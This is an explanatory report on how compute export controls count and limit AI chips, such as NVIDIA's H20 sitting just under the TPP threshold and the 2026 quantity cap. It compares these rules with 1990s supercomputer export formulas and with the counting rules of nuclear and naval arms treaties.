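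It does not separate gaming chips from data center chips, since manufacturers use modern factories for both. The bureau wrote an exemption for gaming chips. If a company does not design or market a chip for data centers, the entry does not apply below a TPP of 4,800, and above that the exporter only has to notify the bureau. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, fell into the notification group. According to CSET, officials and lawyers would look at the company's advertising and at whether the chip has features useful mainly in data centers, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket.

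### How the H20 fell just outside

The new rule came out on October 17, 2023. On November 9, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that NVIDIA already had samples of three chips that complied: the H20, L20 and L2.

The H20 was the most important. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. Its die is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the same density.

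The H20's TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 are both about half of what would put it in 3A090.a. It came much closer to 3A090.b. A chip with a density of 2.9 falls under 3A090.b if its TPP is at least 2,400, and the H20 is 32 short, or 1.3%. At its actual TPP, it would need a density of at least 3.2. NVIDIA could therefore sell the H20 in China without a licence or even a notification.

The three chips each came close to a different limit:

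| Chip | TPP | Density | Limit it narrowly avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

To make the H20, NVIDIA switched off much of an H100. Wccftech reports that only 78 of its 144 processor blocks are active. The inactive blocks still count towards the chip's area, so switching them off lowers both TPP and density. But the H20 has 59% as many active blocks as the H100 and only 15% of its TPP, so NVIDIA must also have slowed the matrix arithmetic in the remaining blocks.

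NVIDIA did not have to weaken anything else. The table compares one H100 with the 6.7 H20s that it takes to match its TPP.

| | One H100 | One H20 | 6.7 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,840 | 2,368 | 15,840 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 642 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 26.8 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 6,020 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 400 W | 2,680 W |

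NVIDIA gave the H20 the full-speed links it had cut from the H800, because the bureau no longer limited link speed. So a group of H20s is well suited to working as one system. For the same total computing speed, it has far more memory and communication capacity than a group of H100s, though it uses almost four times as much power.

The rule did include one limit on combining chips. CSET reads the legal term "integrated circuit" broadly enough to include several chips bonded to one circuit board. On that reading, a manufacturer could not avoid the limit by mounting four small chips on a board and selling the board. In practice, the rule did not add up the chips across a whole server. NVIDIA designed the H20 for servers that hold eight of them, with a combined TPP of 18,944, and sold it in China for well over a year. A separate entry, 4A090, covers computers, but only if they contain a chip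 that 3A090 already covers.

### Memory becomes a concern

The H20 is much slower than the H100 at training, but it is about 20% faster at running some finished models, according to both Patel and colleagues and IFP's *The H20 Problem*. Nearly all of this advantage comes from memory, which the H20 reads 19% faster. A chip has to read a language model's parameters from memory for each new token of an answer, and when it serves only a few users at once, it spends most of its time reading rather than calculating.

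In 2022 and 2023, the bureau had focused on chips for training. IFP argued that this focus was out of date because running models, which the industry calls inference, had also become central to improving them. Developers now have models generate large amounts of text during training, and they get better answers from finished models by letting them run for longer. IFP wanted the government to block H20 shipments and extend the controls to inference chips.

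In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China* describes this as effectively cutting the company off from that market. NVIDIA told investors that the requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the data rate between chips) or a combination of the two. The requirement made interconnect bandwidth a reason for restriction again, 18 months after the bureau dropped it.

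This time the bureau did not rewrite 3A090. The government can impose a licence requirement by writing to a company, and it does not have to publish the letter. In 2022 NVIDIA and the chip designer AMD disclosed that they had received such letters, but when a company asked about them at the public briefing, Kendler would not confirm that they existed. A letter is quick and useful against a single product, but other chip designers cannot look up the limit in the published rules.

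### A limit on quantity

The next change, a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, 2026, loosened the controls. The bureau now reviews licence applications for China case by case, rather than presuming it will refuse them, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,840. That is 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which the government had restricted nine months before this rule. The MI325X is closer to the new limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

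The rule did not change 3A090, so all of these chips still need a licence. The rule applies only to exports from the United States to customers in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a subsidiary in another country, the bureau still reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

Applicants must meet many conditions. They must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. They must describe how the buyer will keep military users from getting access to the chips, including over the internet. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chip's specifications. Applicants must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, but there is no limit on it.

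One condition caps the quantity of a product that can be exported to China and Macau at 50% of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. In the introduction to the rule, the bureau describes this as a share of shipments, but the binding text counts total TPP, from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States until the company applies for the licence. The two methods give the same answer for a single model of chip, because every unit has the same TPP, but they can differ if an application covers several models.

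If NVIDIA has shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, the 50% cap allows it to export up to 200,000 to China, with a total TPP of about 3.2 billion. It cannot export one more, even though that chip would meet the same limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. The cap therefore limits how many chips China can buy, which tests of TPP and density cannot do because they limit only the quality of each chip.

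IFP's estimates suggest that the number of chips exported matters a great deal, even when the chip is the same. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from AI chips produced in 2026. If NVIDIA could export the H200 without restriction, IFP expected the advantage to shrink to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending almost entirely on how many H200s China bought and how widely developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic.

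The cap is fairly loose, however. It depends on American sales, so if American customers buy twice as many H200s, China's allowance doubles. Each product has its own allowance, so a company that introduces another qualifying chip can export more in total. A January 2025 rule had capped total computing power by country, but the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. The current cap applies to China and Macau as a whole, and nothing in it would prevent one customer from putting all 200,000 chips into a single cluster. The bureau would have to prevent that by refusing the licence.

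### Ordinary processors cross the line

Fixed limits can also cover products that the government was not concerned about. CSET examined more than 900 products and found that the rules for AI chips covered some CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run almost every computer. Three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip, which CSET counts as a CPU, may need a full licence for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon processors for data centers appeared to fall into the notification group.

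CSET thinks 3A090 probably covered some CPUs by accident. The bureau's list of chip types for 3A090 does not mention CPUs, although the list for a separate, much lighter control does. CPUs had become better at AI because designers were adding circuits for multiplying matrices, which can spare users from sending the work to a separate AI chip. CSET expected more CPUs to cross the limits as designers kept adding these circuits.

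Manufacturers rarely publish the figure that the TPP formula needs for a CPU, so CSET calculated it from the number of cores and the clock speed. The result depends on which clock speed is used, because a CPU has more than one. Intel's Xeon 8592+ has 64 cores, each able to perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. At 2.9 gigahertz, its top speed with all cores active, its TPP is about 3,040 and its density about 2.0, which puts it in the notification group. At its guaranteed base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 1,990 and the entry does not cover it. CSET used the higher speed where it was available, but noted that the bureau had not settled which one to use.

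CSET expected Intel and AMD to respond by selling versions for China with the matrix circuits disabled, much as NVIDIA had done with its AI chips. It also saw a risk that Chinese customers would switch to domestic CPUs for fear of losing access to American ones. Intel had a lot to lose, since 27% of its 2023 revenue came from China.

### What a per-chip limit is good for

The main advantage of a per-chip limit is that it is easy to apply. An exporter can classify most AI chips from a datasheet and a measurement of the silicon. The classification is the same for every customer, so nobody has to find out how many other chips the buyer owns or whether it plans to connect them. The bureau made the limit easier to apply in 2023 by defining TPP more precisely, after companies complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for "operations".

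A chip is harder to classify before it is made. The US rules also apply to many chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers, and CSET reports that these factories cannot work out TPP or density from the design files. The bureau therefore gave them a simpler test, under which a factory must investigate before making any design that has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory. The test does not work well for CPUs because few of them use such memory.

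Per-chip limits also make computing power more expensive for the buyer, even when they do not prevent the purchase. To match the total TPP of 10,000 H100s, a company would need about 67,000 H20s. The chips alone would draw up to 27 megawatts instead of 7, and the company would need far more servers and network equipment. NVIDIA would also need almost seven times as much silicon to make the chips.

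These costs apply mainly to training and other work that depends on calculation speed. If the company instead ran finished models and was limited by memory bandwidth, about 8,400 H20s would do the work of 10,000 H100s and use less than half the electricity.

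## How did older export rules add up the processors in a computer?

From 1991 to 2006, US export rules written for supercomputers required companies to rate the processors in a powerful computer, combine the ratings and compare the total with a threshold before exporting it. The total was called the computer's composite theoretical performance (CTP) and was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Today's US rules for AI chips instead compare each chip with the limit separately.

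The older export rules had a similar purpose to today's. The US military used powerful computers to design and test weapons, and the government wanted to keep military users in countries like China and Russia from getting them.

### A discount for each extra processor

The CTP formula rated "computing elements", which were typically single arithmetic units. A chip that could do an addition and a multiplication in the same clock cycle counted as two elements. For floating-point arithmetic, an element's theoretical performance (TP) was:

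TP = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + bit length ÷ 96)

The factor in brackets is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers, so operations on shorter numbers counted for more than they do in TPP. A chip that ran twice as fast on 32-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones would have a TP one-third higher in the 32-bit format.

The exporter then ranked the elements from fastest to slowest and added them up:

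CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Each coefficient C reduced the contribution of an element after the first. If the elements shared memory, C was 0.75 for all of them. If they did not, the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) made C depend on the number of elements and the speed of their links:

| Element | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 × k |
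| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 × k |
| 65th to 256th | 0.45 × k |
| 257th onwards | 0.30 × k |

Here k is the total data rate of an element's links divided by 20 megabytes per second, up to a maximum of 1. But if an element's TP was above 50 MTOPS, the exporter ignored k for the 2nd to 12th elements and used the full 0.75.

Suppose a machine has 100 processors without shared memory, each a single element with a TP of 1,000 MTOPS. Here is what they contribute with fast and slow links:

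| Processors | Links at 20 MB/s | Links at 5 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2nd to 12th | 8,250 | 8,250 |
| 13th to 32nd | 15,000 | 3,750 |
| 33rd to 64th | 19,200 | 4,800 |
| 65th to 100th | 16,200 | 4,050 |
| **CTP** | **59,650** | **21,850** |

In late 2000 the limit for China was 28,000 MTOPS, so the machine with fast links would have needed a licence and the one with slow links would not.

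The formula had two weaknesses that mattered for clusters. One was that k stopped rising at 20 megabytes per second, so links faster than that didn't raise the score. Gigabit Ethernet, an inexpensive office technology by 2006, can carry up to 125 megabytes per second.

The other was much more serious. Under the regulations, exporters were not to add processors connected by a local area network, or by any link that relied on software. They had to add processors only if those processors shared memory or used hardware specially designed to combine them. If the 100 processors were in 100 ordinary computers on an office network, exporters would count them as 100 separate machines of 1,000 MTOPS each.

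### Limits that followed the market

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, with the strictest rules for tier 4. China, Russia, India and Israel were in tier 3. The limits for civilian buyers in tier 3 then rose quickly:

| Change announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
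| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months. (Until August 2000, military buyers in these countries faced a lower limit.)

The US government wanted its export limit to stay above the ratings of ordinary business computers. *Export Controls* (2000), by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, explains how the government chose 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The industry expected to be selling eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001, so the government set the limit slightly above that.

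Officials justified the increases by calling such machines "widely available" and "uncontrollable". GAO complained that no law or regulation clearly defined either term.

In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the Defense and Commerce departments, Stanford researchers Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart set out and tested the premises of computer export controls. Controls make sense only if important military work needs powerful computers, countries of concern can do that work, and governments can control the computers.

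To test the last of these, they looked at how machines were built and sold. A government can keep track of a large, expensive machine if the manufacturer sells a few dozen directly to customers who need its engineers to keep the machine running, but it can't keep track of a small workstation that dealers sell by the thousand. The most powerful uncontrollable computer therefore sets a floor, and a threshold below it will not work. If the military work needs no more computing power than that, the controls no longer serve their purpose.

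This test is harder to apply to a computer that the buyer can expand. Suppose a machine has four processor slots and each processor is rated at 10,000 MTOPS. The machine scores 10,000 if it ships with one processor. If the buyer later adds three more, and all four share memory, it scores 10,000 + 3 × 7,500, or 32,500. The first sale would not have needed a licence under the 28,000 limit, although the full machine would have.

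In a 1998 follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer proposed rating such machines by "end-user attainable performance", the highest performance a customer could reach without the manufacturer's help. GAO pointed out that customers could still get around this by linking several computers together or installing a later generation of chips.

### Clusters of uncontrolled computers

GAO reported that by 2000, builders had used readily available parts to make clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. GAO concluded that the control system was "ineffective" because it applied only to individual machines. One of the clusters pictured in its report was at a research center in India, a tier 3 country.

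Building a cluster had become fairly easy. The necessary software was widely available, some of it free on the internet, and universities around the world taught the programming methods. According to an analysis by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, networking added only 10 to 30% to the cost of the computers.

But ratings overstated how well clusters performed. The laboratory estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If that means a third as well for the same rating, the 70,000-MTOPS cluster performed like a purpose-built machine of at most about 23,000 MTOPS, which a Chinese buyer could have imported without a licence. GAO warned against multiplying one computer's rating by the number of computers, since this ignores the time they spend exchanging data.

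Officials at another weapons laboratory, Los Alamos, said running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Officials at Livermore thought this would be less of a problem for India and China, because skilled labour there was plentiful and cheap. Some problems would not run well on clusters, either because programmers could not divide them into parallel parts or because soldiers needed the answer quickly.

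The government's reports to Congress mentioned clustering but did not say that clusters had already passed the new limits. They also listed only 22 military uses of computers, although the 1998 Stanford study had identified 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the January 2001 increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, was also inadequately justified. That increase did bring the limit above the known clusters. A year later the government more than doubled the limit, to 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

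GAO collected twelve ideas for replacing or supplementing the system, most of which did not address clusters. One was to count processors, so that the government would not have to keep raising the limit as chips got faster, but the industry could not agree on what a processor was. Another was to tie the limit to a position on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The limit would then have risen automatically as computers improved, so officials would not have had to guess what the industry would sell next, but it would have risen whether or not the military risk had changed.

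### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the change the previous December. APP is much simpler:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, counting only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A vector processor has instructions and circuits for working on long lists of numbers at once. Officials worried most about traditional supercomputers, which used vector processors. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

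According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), CTP had overstated the scientific power of ordinary processors by up to a factor of two, because it counted short-number operations meant for sound and video. It had also rated machines built from cheap processors too close to vector supercomputers. The new formula's weights corrected for that, using rough averages of the share of peak speed that each kind of machine achieved on real work.

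The change also removed the formula's discounts for later processors and slower links, so the exporter either added a processor in full or left it out. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the exporter added all the servers in a cluster if the manufacturer's own high-performance network connected them. If the servers used a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, the exporter counted only the fastest one.

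The guide's examples show how much depended on the network. The limit in 2006 was 0.75 WT.

| System | Processors | Network between servers | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of four-processor servers | Any number | Ethernet | 0.006 |
| Cray XT3 | 4,096 | Cray's own | 6.4 |
| SGI Altix 4700 | 512 | None (one server) | 0.98 |
| SGI Altix 4700 | 10,240 | InfiniBand and Ethernet | 0.98 |

The Cray and the Ethernet cluster used AMD Opteron processors with the same rating. If each had 4,096 processors, the Cray would score 1,024 times as high as the cluster. The Cray's network was better, but nobody thought it made the machine a thousand times as useful.

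The bureau did this deliberately, because it wanted to restrict a "controllable class" of specialised machines and had given up on controlling the rest. It chose 0.75 WT partly because Chinese institutions had already built clusters from ordinary parts that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. It rejected formulas that included memory or link bandwidth because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

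APP is still in use, and AMD (2026) publishes values for its server processors. The limit has kept rising. In March 2023 it went from 29 WT to 70 WT, which is 93 times the 2006 level. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that large servers of a kind used for banking and health care databases were getting close to 29 WT.

APP counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which is a serious gap for AI. A chip that cannot do 64-bit floating-point operations has an APP of zero, and so does a cluster of a million such chips.

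### Boards and links

Entry 4A003.b of the US control list sets the limit on whole computers. Entry 4A003.c covers circuit boards specially designed to be combined into a machine above that limit, even if each board is well below it. Without this second entry, a manufacturer could avoid the limit by shipping a supercomputer as separate boards for the customer to assemble.

This rule aggregated processors based on what the buyer could build with them. It depended on the boards' design, however many were in the order, and the Export Administration Regulations exempted boards made for a product family whose largest version stayed under the limit. But the rule also left out ordinary computers and processors, because their manufacturers did not specially design them for combination above the limit.

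In 2001, entry 4A003.g applied to equipment specially designed to connect computers to one another at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second. Later versions raised the threshold to 2 gigabytes per second per link. The entry excludes connections inside a computer, passive equipment such as cables, and "network access controllers", the interfaces that connect a computer to a shared network.

One idea in GAO's 2000 report was to control networking equipment much more broadly, which would have addressed clusters directly. Officials and companies told GAO that this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, because the equipment was fairly cheap and made in factories around the world. They thought governments could control only some of the most advanced products, whose buyers still depended on the manufacturer for support.

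### What failed?

The CTP formula was flawed, but its errors were too small to explain what happened. Experts from government, industry and academia who met in December 1997 found that a computer's real performance differed from its rating by up to a factor of two. The limit for China rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002. At that rate, even a perfect formula would have delayed the problem by little more than a year.

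A different threshold would not have solved the problem either. Intel rates one of its later Itanium processors at 160,930 MTOPS, nearly six times the August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS for an entire computer. If the government had kept that limit, it would eventually have had to license individual chips for ordinary servers. Raising the limit avoided this, but gave up control of computers rated between the old and new limits.

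The rules failed mainly because they tried to control goods sold in large numbers. The government could have deleted the exception for office networks and required exporters to add up clusters, but a dealer who sells ten servers cannot know whether the customer is buying another ninety elsewhere or will connect them all next year. Chip companies expected to make tens of thousands of the relevant processors every month. By 2006 the bureau had accepted this and still controlled only machines it could track from the factory to the customer.

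By the Stanford researchers' test, today's leading AI chips are easier to control than those processors were, because they are expensive and very few companies make them. But NVIDIA makes millions of them a year, and buyers can combine them over standard networks. Under the 2006 reading, a data center full of DGX H100 servers connected by InfiniBand would count as one server. A limit that also covered cheaper and weaker chips would be harder to enforce, because there would be more products, sellers and buyers to track.

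## How did arms treaties decide which weapons to count?

Nuclear arms negotiators had a harder tracking problem than the officials who wrote the supercomputer rules. They mainly wanted to limit warheads, which are small enough to move by truck and store indoors. The silos, submarines and bombers that deliver warheads are much larger, and satellites can photograph them. So the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mostly counted these large objects and used fixed rules to assign each one a number of warheads.

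A rule of this kind is an attribution rule, which assigns a counted item a fixed value or an owner regardless of what the item holds or does at the time.

### Launchers instead of warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first agreement, the SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972. It limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold and fire missiles. It stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from building more silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and it capped submarine tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The text reprinted by the National Academies counted modern missiles on any submarine, "regardless of type", so neither side could gain by putting them on an unusual one.

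The agreement's weakness was that it counted a launcher as one however many warheads its missile carried. It did not restrict MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which the United States had just developed and which let one missile carry several warheads that could each hit a different target. The United States was five years ahead of the Soviet Union in this technology, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*. Replacing a one-warhead Minuteman II missile with a three-warhead Minuteman III tripled the warheads in a silo without changing the launcher count.

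SALT I limited the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, and both the United States and the Soviet Union took advantage of this. Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists 192 American Poseidon submarine missiles with 1,920 warheads in September 1990, or ten per missile. The US limit on AI chips has the opposite gap, since it restricts the power of each chip but not the number of chips.

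### One test counted for a whole type

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, added limits on MIRVs. Each country could have 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250. Of these, at most 1,320 could be launchers for MIRVed missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles, and at most 820 could be launchers for MIRVed ICBMs. Each silo, submarine tube or bomber counted as one toward the total, and each country chose its own mix.

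Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile held, but each side could follow the other's test flights, so the 1979 US-Soviet treaty relied on tests. Under the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), if a missile type had ever flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the type had also flown with one. Similarly, if one launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type counted as launchers of MIRVed missiles, except those for testing and training.

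One clause went further and counted every ICBM launcher in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas of the Soviet Union as MIRVed. The treaty gives no reason, but the Soviet Union kept some missiles without MIRVs there, in silos that looked much like those of its MIRVed RS-18 missiles. American satellites could not reliably tell the two apart, so the Soviet Union had to use part of its MIRV allowance on silos that held no MIRVs.

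The treaty required any newly built or converted launchers for MIRVed missiles to look different from other launchers. Similarly, an aircraft of a heavy bomber type counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers built on a bomber design and promised to give them such features within six months.

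Counting launchers also created ways around the limits, which negotiators tried to close with more rules. A country could put a bigger missile in the same silo, so the treaty limited any increase in a silo's volume to 32%. It could also keep spare missiles beside each silo and fire them one after another, so the treaty banned rapid reloading and restricted storage at launch sites. The treaty still counted launchers that were in reserve or under repair.

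Neither country ratified SALT II, but both observed it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Assigned warheads under START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, or START I, was the first of these treaties to limit warheads directly. It allowed each side up to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 6,000 warheads attributed to them. The official American commentary, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, explains that "warhead" meant "a unit of account", not a physical object. The treaty called the physical object a "reentry vehicle".

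START assigned each existing missile type an agreed number of warheads. The U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* lists 336 American Trident II submarine missiles in January 2009 at eight warheads each, for a total of 2,688, and 104 Russian SS-18 missiles at ten each, for 1,040. American analysts could check the Russian figure just by counting silos and multiplying by ten. An empty silo counted as full, so Russia could not lower its total by claiming to have removed a missile.

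The U.S. State Department's text of the *START Treaty* counted a new type of missile as carrying the highest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test. It also counted each time a missile went through the motions of releasing a reentry vehicle without letting one go. Otherwise a country could have practised releasing ten from a missile that carried three, and the missile would have counted as carrying only three.

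That still left the possibility of testing a large missile with very few reentry vehicles and adding more later. The negotiators dealt with this through the "40 percent rule", which set a minimum for most new types:

minimum warheads = 0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down

The minimum number of warheads counted for a missile is 40% of its throw-weight, roughly the load it can deliver, divided by the weight of one reentry vehicle. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and reentry vehicles of 100 kilograms, that gives 4.4, which rounds down to 4. The commentary notes that modern missiles used about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, so a realistic estimate would be 5. The Soviet Union insisted on 40% because some of its designs were less efficient.

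Bombers could count as far fewer warheads than they carried. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it could carry up to 20. A Soviet one counted as eight and could carry up to 16. These lower counts applied to the first 150 American bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones, and any others counted at the full number they were equipped for. The United States could therefore have up to 1,500 uncounted cruise missiles and the Soviet Union 1,440, which the commentary calls "roughly comparable". A bomber that carried only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead.

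A country could lower the number of warheads assigned to a missile, within strict limits. If it removed more than two warheads from a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one. It could not base ICBMs of the same type together if their assigned numbers differed. Before the treaty, the Soviet Union had cut its SS-N-18 submarine missile from seven warheads to three and destroyed all the old platforms. American negotiators accepted the lower number but counted the four warheads removed from each missile against the Soviet Union's total allowance for such reductions.

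### Real warheads under New START

New START, signed in April 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed. It replaced the number of warheads assigned to each missile with a count of the reentry vehicles actually on it, according to the official commentary in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. This depended on inspectors being able to check the missiles. An empty silo no longer added to the warhead count, but it did count towards the limit of 800, which was meant to stop either side from keeping a large stock of launchers ready to load.

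The old START I counting method had become very inaccurate for the United States. According to the Arms Control Association, the country had removed more warheads from its missiles than it could deduct under the treaty, so each Trident still counted as carrying eight warheads although most carried fewer.

Bombers were the exception because neither country kept nuclear weapons on them from day to day, so a count of real loads would have given zero. The negotiators instead counted each bomber as one warhead. According to the commentary, this low figure is justified because bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike, which makes them less dangerous than missiles.

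A small invented force shows how much the rules matter. Suppose that its owner has never formally lowered any missile's assigned number.

| Weapons | Load or capacity | START I warheads | New START warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Trident II missiles with 4 warheads each | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| 40 Minuteman III missiles with 1 warhead each | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| 10 empty Minuteman III silos | 0 | 30 | 0 |
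| 10 B-52 bombers equipped for 20 cruise missiles each | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 B-2 bombers equipped for 16 bombs each | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **400** | **415** | **135** |

The START I total is close to the true capacity of 400 only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. It counts 190 too many weapons on the missiles and 175 too few on the bombers. New START counts the missiles' load exactly but misses 265 of the 280 weapons that the bombers could carry.

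The two treaties' rules also create different incentives. If the owner doubled the load on each Trident to eight warheads, the START I total would stay at 415, while the New START total would rise by 80. Buying another B-52 would add ten warheads to the START I total and one to the New START total.

The actual American totals changed in the same direction. In January 2009, under START I, the United States had 5,576 warheads on 1,198 missiles and bombers. In the first New START count, in February 2011, it had 1,800 warheads on 882 missiles and bombers (Collina, 2011, *It's Official*). Missiles and bombers fell by about a quarter and warheads by two thirds. Some of this was a real reduction, but much of it came from the change in counting rules. The new rule of one warhead per bomber would alone have cut the 2009 total by 846, because the 216 bombers then counted as 1,062 warheads.

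The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* objected that the bomber rule would let Russia load a bomber with MIRVed ICBMs and count the whole aircraft as one warhead. Neither country deployed anything like that while the treaty lasted. The undercount of ordinary bombs and cruise missiles was more significant. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that about 1,000 of these weapons were set aside for American bombers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the rule also overstated the number of deployed weapons, if "deployed" meant loaded on an aircraft.

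New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits US and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Two days later, the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the main limits during negotiations, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), and there were still no negotiations in December. On November 19, the United States, Russia and China announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

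### Limits on ships and on fleets

Unlike the negotiators of these treaties, who could simply add up warheads, negotiators of the naval treaties between the world wars had to consider whether many small weapons could replace a large one. They counted tons of displacement, a measure of a ship's weight.

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each and also capped the total tonnage of each signatory's battleships. The caps were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The United States could therefore have 15 battleships of the maximum size. It could have more if it built smaller ones, but the same cap on total tonnage would apply.

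For cruisers, the next size down, the treaty limited each ship to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of ships. Those figures were close to those of the largest British cruisers of the time. All five navies soon began building cruisers at or near both limits, which became the standard design. Britain, Japan and the United States tried and failed to agree on a total at Geneva in 1927. The treaty was one cause of this building, but navies that could not build battleships also had shipyards and money to spare, and Britain wanted many cruisers to protect its trade. The same kind of rule, a limit per chip, led to NVIDIA's H20, which has a TPP 1.3% below the nearest limit.

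The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added totals for the smaller classes. France and Italy did not accept them, so they bound only three navies:

| Total tonnage allowed | United States | Britain and its dominions | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
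| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The Washington treaty limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers but defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. Japan therefore designed a carrier of about 8,000 tons, the *Ryujo*, which would not count. The London treaty closed this gap by counting carriers of any size.

Classing cruisers by the size of their guns created another loophole. Japan built four *Mogami*-class cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, which put them in the lighter class. Their hulls were big enough for heavier guns from the start, and after leaving the treaty system, Japan replaced the 6.1-inch guns with ten 8-inch guns per ship. A rule that classed each ship by the largest guns its hull could support would have put them in the heavier class, much as "end-user attainable performance" would have rated an expandable computer at its full size.

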